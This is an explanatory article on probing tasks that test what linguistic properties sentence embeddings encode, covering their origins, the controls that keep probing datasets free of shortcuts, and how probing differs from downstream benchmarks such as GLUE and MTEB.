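# Probing tasks for linguistic knowledge in embeddings, and how they differ from downstream benchmarks

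## What is a probing task?

A probing task is a small classification problem that tests whether a model's internal description of a text contains information about one linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb. The description is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them, so researchers train a classifier to predict the property from the list and measure how often it is right. The method comes from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and took a settled form between 2015 and 2018.

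### Embeddings, encoders and downstream tasks

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes to represent a word or a sentence. Methods such as word2vec learn one vector for each word in their vocabulary by predicting which words occur near each other, so words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. In these embeddings, a word form has the same vector in every sentence. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, gives the example of the verb *put*, which has the same vector whether it is in the present or past tense.

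A sentence embedding represents a sentence of any length as one vector of fixed length. Averaging the word vectors takes the least computation, but it ignores word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get identical embeddings. The alternative is a neural network that processes the words in sequence. Much of the early work used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which updates an internal state at every word; the state after the last word can serve as the embedding. The model, or part of a model, that turns text into embeddings is called the encoder.

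An encoder learns by training on some other task. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) describes a common method, in which researchers train the encoder with a second network, a decoder, that uses the encoder's vector to produce the original sentence (as in an auto-encoder), a translation, or the neighbouring sentences. After training, they discard the decoder and keep the encoder for general-purpose use.

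People use embeddings for downstream tasks, which are closer to an application, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence entails another. Before probing, researchers usually compared two sentence encoders by testing both on such tasks. The results show which encoder's embeddings are more useful for the task, but very little about what information either encoder's embeddings contain.

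An encoder is frozen when the researcher leaves it unchanged while training a classifier on its output. Without freezing, the encoder could learn about tense from the classifier's training labels. A good result would then show what the encoder can learn, but the probing task is meant to test what it has already stored.

### One task from start to finish

For example, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a tense task in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, ran an automatic parser over them, and labelled each sentence "present" or "past" according to the parser's tag for the verb of the main clause. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for choosing the classifier's settings and 10,000 for the final test, with the two labels equally common in each set. No main-verb form appeared in more than one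 set, so if *walked* is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a test sentence. Memorising a list of past-tense verbs from the training sentences therefore doesn't help a classifier on the test.

Next they passed each sentence through a frozen encoder and kept the vector. They trained a small neural network on the 100,000 vectors, each labeled "past" or "present", without giving it the sentences themselves. Then they gave the network the vectors of the test sentences and counted its correct answers.

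Guessing the tense of a sentence's main verb yields 50% accuracy, and a classifier that knows only the number of words in the sentence reaches 56.5%. With vectors from an LSTM encoder trained to translate English into German, the classifier reaches 90.5%. With plain averages of word vectors, which contain no information about word order and so can't mark which verb is the main one, it still reaches 89.1%. The LSTM result is therefore weaker evidence that the encoder stores tense than it would seem without this comparison.

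Chance is therefore too lenient a comparison. Conneau and colleagues attribute the averages' high score to redundancy in ordinary prose. The verbs in a sentence usually share a tense, and in 95.2% of their test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common one. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting the most common tense, without identifying the main clause. The averages serve here as a baseline, a deliberately limited system that shows how well one can do without the knowledge being tested. The translation encoder scores 40 points above chance but only 1.4 points above this baseline.

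### The form of the experiment

In symbols, let *s* be a sentence, *f* the encoder and *f(s)* the embedding, a vector of *k* numbers. The classifier *g* takes that vector and returns a predicted label:

ẑ = *g*(*f*(*s*))

Training adjusts only *g*, so that its predictions match the true labels *z* on the training sentences. In the simplest case, *g* is linear. It has a weight vector *w_c* and a constant *b_c* for each label *c*, computes the score *w_c* · *f*(*s*) + *b_c*, and picks the label with the highest score. Köhn proved that a classifier of this type gives each label a single convex region of the vector space, so any point on the line between two points classified as "past" is also classified as "past". High accuracy with a linear classifier therefore means that items with the same label lie together and that flat boundaries can separate them from the rest.

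The classifier *g* is the probe. The probing task is the dataset: the sentences, their labels and the rule that the prediction must come from the embedding alone. Usage varies in the literature. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, use "probes" for the tasks themselves, which they describe as "linguistic micro tasks", and then solve each task with four different classifiers. It is useful to distinguish the probe from the task because a leaky dataset and an overly powerful classifier both produce high scores but need different fixes.

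In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probing score depends on the probe, the model under study, the data used to train that model and the probing dataset. The 90.5% above therefore reflects all four, not just the encoder.

By itself, a high score indicates only that a classifier of that kind can recover the property from the vector. It doesn't show how much of the result is due to the probe itself, or whether the original model uses that information.

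### Where the idea came from

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, one by Gupta and colleagues and one by Köhn. Köhn was dissatisfied with evaluations that used embeddings in a parser or another large system, because it is hard to tell from their results what the embeddings contribute. Using treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) in seven languages, he trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, case, gender, number or tense from its vector alone. He compared their results with a lower bound, calculated by always guessing the most common label, and an upper bound, calculated by giving each word form its own most frequent label. He reasoned that a classifier with one vector per form can hardly do better than this. The stronger embeddings came close to the upper bound.

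A year later, Köhn (2016), in *Evaluating Embeddings using Syntax-based Classification Tasks as a Proxy for Parser Performance*, named his approach "syneval" and asked whether it could replace testing embeddings inside a parser, which takes far more work. He called the results inconclusive.

Several groups moved from probing words to probing sentences at about the same time. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation system to see how much syntax it had learned without being given any explicit grammar. They also introduced the tense task. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, paid more attention to how the test sentences were constructed. In one experiment, every sentence contained the word *school*, and the classifier had to say whether the school was doing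 the action or undergoing it. The sentences mixed active and passive voice, so the presence of a particular word did not reveal the answer. Two kinds of averaged word vectors scored about 48%, no better than chance. Skip-thought vectors, which come from an encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 91.15%, though Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that rough word-order cues may be enough to solve the task in such simple sentences.

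Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, credit this paper with introducing probing, though by Belinkov's account the practice began a year before the word was used for it. Adi and colleagues used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks", and Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who worked on recurrent and recursive networks, used "diagnostic classifiers". The term "probing task" became common with Conneau and colleagues.

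### An early example: length, words and order

The study by Adi and colleagues shows the method at its plainest, and it already contains most of the precautions that later work had to develop. They chose what they considered the three most basic facts about any sequence, namely how long it is, what is in it and in what order. From 200,000 Wikipedia sentences they made three tasks:

- **Length.** From the sentence vector, the probe predicts which of eight length ranges the sentence falls into. Always naming the most common range gives 20.1%.
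- **Word content.** The probe gets the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and decides whether the word occurs in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
- **Word order.** The probe gets the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and decides which came earlier. Chance is again 50%.

In the word-content task, when the absent words were drawn at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually "present" without using the sentence. Adi and colleagues therefore chose each absent word from words that were a correct answer for some other sentence.

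They compared averaged word vectors with LSTM auto-encoders, each with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, and used a neural network with one hidden layer as the probe. With enough dimensions, the LSTM vectors gave 82% to 87% accuracy on length, and at 1,000 dimensions they gave 91% on order. On word content, small averaged vectors beat the LSTMs by a wide margin. The surprising results were that averaged vectors gave 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order, even though an average does not explicitly record length and discards word order.

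A probe can recover sentence length from averaged word vectors for a statistical reason. Suppose that the numbers in the word vectors scatter around zero, independently, with variance σ². The average over *n* words then has variance σ²/*n* in each coordinate, and the expected squared length of a *k*-dimensional vector is *k*σ²/*n*. Longer sentences therefore tend to have shorter vectors, which the probe can detect. Adi and colleagues found this shrinkage in their data. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the probe does not rely mainly on words that are typical of long sentences.

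Most of the averaged vectors' 70% accuracy on word order came from regularities in English. English words have habitual positions, so a probe can often guess which of two words came first without seeing the sentence. Adi and colleagues tested this by retraining the probe on the two word vectors alone. The sentence vector turned out to have added only about 3 of the 20 points above chance for the averages, but much more for the LSTM. On sentences with randomly shuffled words, the averages dropped to chance, while the LSTM vectors did nearly as well as before. The averages are a good test of these controls because averaging discards word order, so the right answer was known in advance. The original accuracy score alone would not have shown how little the averaged vectors contributed.

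Adi and colleagues also scored the auto-encoders in the ordinary way, by how closely the decoder's output matched the original sentence. That score kept rising with the size of the vector, while accuracy on word content peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell. They guess that a large decoder has learned enough about English to fill in words that the encoder has dropped. Anyone who picked an encoder by its reconstruction score would therefore have picked the wrong one for a task that depends on word identity.

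Adi and colleagues acknowledge that all three properties are superficial. Predicting them successfully shows that the encoding preserves surface information, but not that it captures grammar or meaning.

### The case for small questions

Conneau and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring probing tasks. First, the questions are simple, so the answers are easier to interpret. It is hard to say how a system, or even a human reader, recognises that "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" expresses an opinion. Second, simple questions make it easier to control for biases in the data. In one popular entailment dataset, for example, a system can get good accuracy just by checking for negation words. Third, the method works with any encoder that produces a vector, whatever its internal design.

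Eger and colleagues similarly argue that probing tasks have two advantages over benchmarks such as GLUE, a collection of downstream tasks. Probing tasks test specific knowledge that an application may mix with other things, and because they are artificial, researchers can better keep biases and accidental regularities out of them.

These claims about the method are not equally certain. The method works with any encoder almost by definition, but a fair comparison between encoders requires more than a common format. Adi and colleagues also tested skip-thought vectors, which have 4,800 dimensions and were trained on a different corpus, and called the direct comparison "unfair".

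The claim about bias is false if it means that probing datasets are free of shortcuts. Even with balanced labels and separate verb forms, the tense task left the other verbs in the sentence as a cue. The claim is more defensible if it means that shortcuts are easier to identify and measure when the target is a single, well-defined property. Conneau and colleagues could name the shortcut and count how often it was available, whereas it is hard to see what the corresponding count would be for the movie review. Bacon and Regier could then test the tense shortcut directly, using sentences such as "we know who won", where another verb has a different tense from the main one. In English, Spanish, French and Italian, they found that a probe on summed word vectors tended to make more errors as the number of conflicting words grew.

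## Why can a GLUE score not show what an embedding encodes?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English tasks with a public leaderboard. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from existing datasets to reward models whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. Its score is a poor guide to what an embedding encodes because most of the tasks require several abilities at once, and a system can guess many of the labels from accidental patterns in the data. Researchers also usually retrain the encoder on each task, which changes the embeddings before they are tested.

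### Nine tasks and one average

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
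| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | two correlations with human ratings |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | accuracy |

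The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases.

To get a GLUE score, researchers train a model on the training sets, run it on the test sentences and upload its predictions to a website. If a task has two measures, the site averages them first. It then averages the nine task scores equally, so WNLI, which has 634 training examples, counts as much as MNLI, which has 393,000.

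GLUE leaves the design of the model open. In the simplest baseline, a bidirectional LSTM turns each sentence into a vector, and a small neural network classifies it. For a pair of sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the network receives *u*, *v*, and their elementwise absolute differences |*u* − *v*| and products. Other baselines compare the words of the two sentences before forming any sentence vector. The rules also allow models that never form one, and the scores of those models can't show what a sentence embedding encodes.

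Even when a model produces a sentence embedding, its average score doesn't show how it did on each task. Two baselines, this LSTM and InferSent, both averaged 63.9. The LSTM was trained from scratch for each task, while InferSent was trained beforehand on entailment and then frozen. With all measures multiplied by 100, the LSTM scored 15.7 on CoLA and InferSent only 4.5, but InferSent was about 11 points better on STS-B. On WNLI, no baseline beat always guessing the most common label, so Wang and colleagues gave them all the 65.1% that this guess earns. This adds 7.2 points to every baseline's average.

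### One sentence pair, several abilities

Four of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence implies about another. The largest of the four, MNLI (or MultiNLI), follows the design of an earlier dataset, SNLI. In SNLI, the first sentence (the premise) is a photo caption, and a crowd worker wrote the second (the hypothesis). In one SNLI example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

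The right label is "contradiction". To work this out, a reader has to know what *selling* means and that people who sell sticks usually want money for them rather than other goods. The reader must also see from the syntax that the woman, not the men, is selling, and understand that *not* and *any* together deny every sale. Finally, the reader must assume that both sentences are about the same woman and that her sticks are the bamboo ones.

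If a model answers "neutral", any of these steps may have gone wrong. NLI is broad by design. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the view that a system good at NLI must handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding". This breadth makes NLI attractive as a general test, but it also makes a wrong answer hard to trace to any one cause.

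A right answer is no easier to interpret, because in this item the word *not* is enough for a good guess.

### Answers without the premise

SNLI workers had to write three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. They found quick ways to do this. Gururangan and colleagues found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong signs of contradiction. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as *dog* with *animal*, and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a cause. They may have learned some of these habits from the instructions, where "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors".

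Such regularities are called dataset artifacts. To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without the premises. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one should do little better than always predicting the most common label, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI. FastText reached 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the most common label gives about 35%.

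Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets, using a neural encoder instead of word counts. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. Other researchers had converted one of these datasets automatically from annotations of the roles that people and things play in an event. On that dataset, the classifier reached 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published system, which used both sentences, had reached 80.6%.

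On the other four datasets, the classifier always predicted the most common label. One of these was SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Yet Lai and Hockenmaier had reported in 2014 that SICK contains the negation-word shortcut that Conneau and colleagues warned about. Both results can be right, because the negation cue may depend on comparing the two sentences, or the neural classifier may have failed to find it in so few examples. A limited baseline's failure rules out only the shortcuts that the baseline could have learned.

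To test whether full NLI systems, which also see the premise, rely on these artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had misclassified. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. But the hypothesis alone had led fastText to the wrong label on every hard item, so a system that gets 72.7% of them right must be learning a lot from the premise. The overall score of 86.5% combines these two sources of success and does not show how much each contributes.

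Removing the artifacts afterwards is difficult. If one deletes every contradiction that contains *no*, the word becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracy for hypothesis-only classifiers on NLI data that language models wrote. These classifiers also did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share artifacts of their own. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never* as the main cues for contradiction in SNLI.

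### Right answers from overlapping words

Other shortcuts use both sentences, so a hypothesis-only test can't detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models follow three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap.** A premise entails any sentence made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
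- **Subsequence.** A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

These rules are wrong, but they work well on MNLI. Its training data contains 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn those pairs as a separate pattern and keep the rule.

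McCoy and colleagues used templates to build a test set called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule. The rule gives the right answer for only half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which had been pretrained on a large amount of text, partly by predicting hidden words, and then fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% correct, but they did about equally well on both labels.

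McCoy and colleagues think BERT's embeddings probably do distinguish subjects from objects, but that the MNLI training data did too little to make the model use this information. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires at least that distinction. And when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size, the retrained BERT did very well on HANS.

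The retraining result is the weaker of these two arguments because BERT could have learned HANS's templates from the added pairs. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some sentence types from the added pairs, BERT did well on some of the withheld types and failed completely on others. Still, the agreement result is enough to show that a downstream failure does not imply a gap in the embedding. A model can have information about a property but not use it because its training task seldom rewarded doing so. A probing task avoids this problem because its training labels are the property itself.

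### Labels and training are separate differences

Comparisons between probing and benchmarks often conflate two differences. The first is whether a label represents a single linguistic property or a judgement that draws on many. The second is whether the encoder stays frozen while the classifier trains. GLUE differs from probing in both ways, because its labels draw on many properties and fine-tuned models have dominated it. Problems caused by one difference are therefore easily blamed on the other.

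*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) introduced a toolkit that lets different groups compare sentence encoders under the same conditions. Its downstream tasks include classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews, classifying questions by the kind of answer they require, detecting paraphrases, and recognizing entailment. For most of these tasks, the toolkit keeps the encoder frozen and trains a logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer on its embeddings, much as in a probing experiment. The ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues were later added to the toolkit. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) could therefore run both kinds of task on the same eleven sets of embeddings in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. The encoders were frozen throughout, so the two kinds of task differed in their labels and not in whether the encoder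 was trained.

| Evaluation | Purpose | Label | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense task of Conneau and colleagues | find out whether an embedding contains a property | one linguistic property | frozen |
| SentEval's downstream tasks | compare how useful embeddings are | a judgement that draws on several abilities | frozen |
| GLUE with InferSent | compare encoders on a shared set of tasks | mostly the same | frozen |
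| GLUE with BERT | compare whole systems after training | mostly the same | fine-tuned on the task |

A fine-tuned BERT's result on MNLI depends on what it learned from 393,000 labelled pairs as well as from pretraining. Freezing the encoder solves that problem, but the task's labels may still be predictable from several kinds of information. On SICK's entailment task, Conneau and Kiela obtained 78.5% with plain averages of word vectors, compared with about 57% for always giving the most common label. Averages discard word order, so most of what a classifier needs for this task must be available without it. InferSent reached 86.3% on the same task. The extra eight points could come from word order, from better handling of negation, or from InferSent's training on many other entailment pairs, and we can't tell which from the score.

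### Where the border blurs

CoLA, one of GLUE's own tasks, is much like a probing task. The model judges whether a single sentence is acceptable English, and the examples come from books and articles on linguistic theory. Among the GLUE baselines, frozen encoders did badly, with averaged word vectors scoring 0.0 and the best frozen encoder 7.7, while models trained directly on CoLA reached up to 35.0. The frozen encoders' scores are in effect the results of a probing experiment on acceptability.

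CoLA scores are hard to interpret because a sentence can be unacceptable for many reasons. In one of Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, a classifier also has to pick out malformed sentences, but the fault is always that two adjacent words have been swapped. A low score on either task points to a problem with grammar, but the probing task narrows it to word order.

GLUE also includes a small diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the average. Wang and colleagues wrote its 1,100 NLI examples by hand and tagged each one with the phenomena it illustrates, such as double negation, relative clauses or world knowledge. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" doesn't entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", although the reverse holds. They kept the two sentences in each pair as similar as possible. To check for artifacts, they trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI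 and MNLI and ran them on the set. Accuracy was 32.7% and 36.4% respectively, close to chance.

GLUE's diagnostic set brings a downstream task closer to probing because results can be broken down by linguistic phenomenon. But the label is still entailment. Researchers test a model's MNLI classifier on sentences that contain double negation, rather than training a classifier to detect it. The classifier can also still rely on shortcuts. Most of the baselines did relatively well on statements about *all* members of a group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the word *all* was often enough to predict the label. They advise using the set to compare models, not to compare one model's scores across categories, so it can't show that a model is better at relative clauses than at negation.

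### The case for downstream benchmarks

GLUE and SentEval were not meant to explain embeddings. Conneau and Kiela hold that a general-purpose embedding is valuable for its transferability, meaning how much it helps with tasks it was not made for. Someone who needs an encoder to sort customer complaints wants to know how well it sorts similar text, and evidence that it stores the depth of a sentence's parse tree doesn't tell them that. To use probing scores as a substitute, they would need to know how closely those scores correlate with downstream scores, which can't be measured without running the downstream tasks.

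Mixing abilities is also less of a fault from this point of view, because real applications mix them too. A shortcut matters little to a user whose data contains the same regularity, but it matters a great deal when the data changes.

The defence is weaker when people treat a GLUE score as a measure of language understanding in general. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises GLUE and its successor because their creators presented them as general-purpose evaluations and the field came to accept the scores as a general marker of progress. A good score shows that an embedding is useful for GLUE's nine tasks, but not how far that usefulness carries over to other tasks.

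### After GLUE

GLUE stopped being a hard test after little more than a year. According to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), scores rose from 66.5 for a system that used ELMo, an earlier pre-trained model, to 80.2 for BERT. By early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert humans. Yet on GLUE's own diagnostic set, models had reached only 0.42, compared with an average of 0.80 for human annotators, and they scored at or below chance on some phenomena.

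SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, including answering questions about short passages and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. It kept the averaged score and the diagnostic set. Microsoft's DeBERTa model soon passed the human estimate on this benchmark too, scoring 90.3 against 89.8 in January 2021.

Models can pass the human estimate on a benchmark without saturating it, because their scores may still differ measurably. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level observed. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined showed saturation, and older ones were more likely to show it.

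Newer tests have replaced GLUE for large language models. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists MMLU, BIG-bench, HELM and GPQA among them, which cover factual knowledge and reasoning as well as language. Researchers often give a model few or no worked examples and score its answers, so the results reveal even less about any particular embedding than GLUE's did.

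*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which is designed specifically for embeddings. Its 58 datasets cover eight types of task, chosen to reflect how people use embeddings. These include search and clustering, which SentEval lacked. By July 2026, MTEB had become the de facto reference leaderboard for text embeddings, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026).

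MTEB leaves the encoder unchanged, as probing does. For classification, it trains a logistic regression on the embeddings. Most of the other tasks train no classifier at all and instead compare embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. The two procedures can rank the same encoders differently. Muennighoff and colleagues report these scores for averaged vectors from BERT, without fine-tuning, and from GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word:

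| Task type | BERT | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 61.7 | 57.3 |
| Sentence similarity | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Retrieval (search) | 10.6 | 21.6 |

BERT is ahead on tasks where a trained classifier can pick out the useful directions in the vectors, and behind on tasks where every direction counts towards the similarity. This is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with an embedding containing information that a classifier can recover even though it hardly affects the distances between texts. A poor retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

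In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and selected smaller benchmarks from it. The current English version has 41 tasks. To choose them, they used regression to predict each task's scores from the others and repeatedly dropped the most predictable task. This saves computing time and largely preserves the ranking of the models. However, the method selects tasks for ranking rather than diagnosis, because it treats two tasks that require different abilities as redundant if the same models happen to do well on both.

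*BidirLM* (2026) uses the English and multilingual versions alongside newer members of the family for images and audio. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that the English version now has two headline averages. One is the mean over all tasks, and the other averages within each of the seven task types and then across them. A type with many datasets, such as retrieval, therefore has more weight in the first average.

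Neither average shows how well a model handles changes in the text. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in MTEB datasets, then scored embedding models again. Human raters judged that the rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning. On English datasets, scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or by 4.6 without the translations, which are an unfair test for models meant only for English. NV-Embed-v2, which ranked first on the original texts, dropped to fourth. Models also differed in which changes lowered their scores. Making texts longer or shorter barely affected one model but disrupted all the others. Scores for each type of change are more informative than a single average, but a drop after paraphrasing still doesn't show whether the problem lies in how the embedding encodes syntax,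 negation or word meaning.

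## How is a probing dataset built to test one property of a sentence?

Researchers can take sentences for a probing task from ordinary text or generate them. Ordinary text needs a lot of filtering, because the property being tested usually correlates with something easier to detect, such as sentence length. Generated sentences allow tighter control, but they are less like the text that encoders are trained on.

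Conneau and colleagues filtered a corpus of books to build ten probing tasks. They wanted each task to take a single sentence embedding as its only input and to be easy to label in bulk. Large training sets allow a probe with many parameters, which may be necessary if a linear classifier can't extract the property from the embedding. They also wanted to control for nuisance factors such as word cues and sentence length, and to cover a wide range of linguistic phenomena, though they don't claim the tasks are exhaustive.

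### Ten tasks from one corpus

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus. The length limits (5 to 28 words) and the sizes of the three sets are the same as in the tense task. Where a label depends on grammar, Conneau and colleagues took it from the Stanford Parser, a program that tags each word with its part of speech and groups the words into phrases.

| Group | Task | Classes | Example | Label |
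|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 6 | "She had not come all this way to let one stupid wagon …" | 21–25 words |
| Surface | Word content | 1,000 | "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something …" | *wrote* |
| Syntactic | Bigram shift | 2 | "This new was information." | two words swapped |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | 8 | "But right now, … my past, my fears, and my thoughts were my business." | depth 5 |
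| Syntactic | Top constituents | 20 | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine." | adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Semantic | Tense | 2 | "The anger in his voice surprised even himself." | past |
| Semantic | Subject number | 2 | "The hobbits waited patiently." | plural |
| Semantic | Object number | 2 | "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine." | singular |
| Semantic | Semantic odd man out | 2 | "… I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful." | modified (originally *ploy*) |
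| Semantic | Coordination inversion | 2 | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories." | clauses swapped |

In the rows for tense and object number, the sentences come from the top-constituents task and the labels follow from the labelling rules.

The surface tasks require only counting or spotting words, not knowledge of language. For the word content task, Conneau and colleagues ranked the words of the corpus by frequency, took those between ranks 2,000 and 3,000, and kept sentences that contain exactly one of them. The list of target words that Hugging Face (2020) published with its copy of the data includes both *student* and *students*, so different forms of the same word count as separate targets. The list also includes many first names, as expected in a corpus of books.

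The syntactic tasks concern how the words are arranged. Bigram shift swaps one pair of adjacent words (a bigram) in half of the sentences. The other two tasks use the parser's tree, which divides the sentence into phrases, then into smaller phrases, down to single words. Tree depth is the length of the longest path from the top of the tree to a word. The example in the table has 22 tokens in full, counting punctuation, but its depth is only 5 because the phrases in its long subject are listed side by side, not nested. Top constituents are the phrases immediately below the sentence node. This task has 20 classes, one for each of the 19 most frequent sequences of these phrases and one for all other sequences.

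Few readers could say how deep a sentence's syntax tree is. But Conneau and colleagues argue that people must compute something similar to parse a sentence, and they cite suggestive evidence that the brain tracks it.

The semantic tasks also depend on structure, but they require some understanding of what the sentence describes. In semantic odd man out, the probe has to detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another word of the same part of speech. In coordination inversion, half of the sentences have had the two clauses around their conjunction swapped. These sentences are still grammatical, so to detect the swap, the probe needs some information about the order in which people normally present ideas.

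Conneau and colleagues class tense and number as semantic tasks, though most grammar books would treat them as grammar. They argue that a model that treats each word as an unanalysed unit has no access to the *-ed* in *walked* or the *-s* in *hobbits*, so it has to rely on what the sentence denotes, such as whether the event took place in the past. This argument is weaker for encoders that split words into pieces, because the ending may then be a unit of its own. They concede that the boundary between the syntactic and semantic tasks is "somewhat arbitrary". An average over the five "semantic" tasks is hard to interpret because it mixes recognising a plural noun with judging whether a sentence makes sense.

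### What each control prevents

If 80% of the sentences had plural subjects, a classifier could score 80% by always answering "plural". Conneau and colleagues therefore balanced the classes, so giving the same answer every time earns 50% on the two-class tasks and 5% on top constituents. The other three tasks are less evenly balanced. Always giving the most common label earns 20.0% on sentence length, where six equal classes would give 16.7%. It earns 17.9% instead of 12.5% on tree depth, and 0.5% instead of 0.1% on word content. These differences are small, but the measured figure is a better baseline than one divided by the number of classes. The number of tree depth classes is also uncertain, because Conneau and colleagues report eight, from 5 to 12, while Hugging Face lists seven, from 5 to 11.

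A probe can memorise words even when the classes are balanced. In both number tasks, therefore, no target noun form occurs in more than one of the three sets, just as no main-verb form does in the tense task. In semantic odd man out, the same rule applies to the intruding words. Without it, a probe could learn that *spoonful* is often an intruder.

Tree depth needs a different control because long sentences usually have deep trees. A probe could estimate depth from length, which can be recovered even from averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues chose sentences with what they call a structured sampling procedure, designed to remove this correlation. To check, they trained a linear classifier on the number of words alone. It scored 18.1% on tree depth, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common label, so the sampling seems to have worked. It scored 9.3% on top constituents, nearly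 double the 5.0% for a constant answer, and also beat chance on tense. On the other two-class tasks it never exceeded 50.6%. This is a fairly weak test, however, because with two classes a linear classifier can only divide the sentences at a single length, so it could not separate out a class whose sentences were all of medium length.

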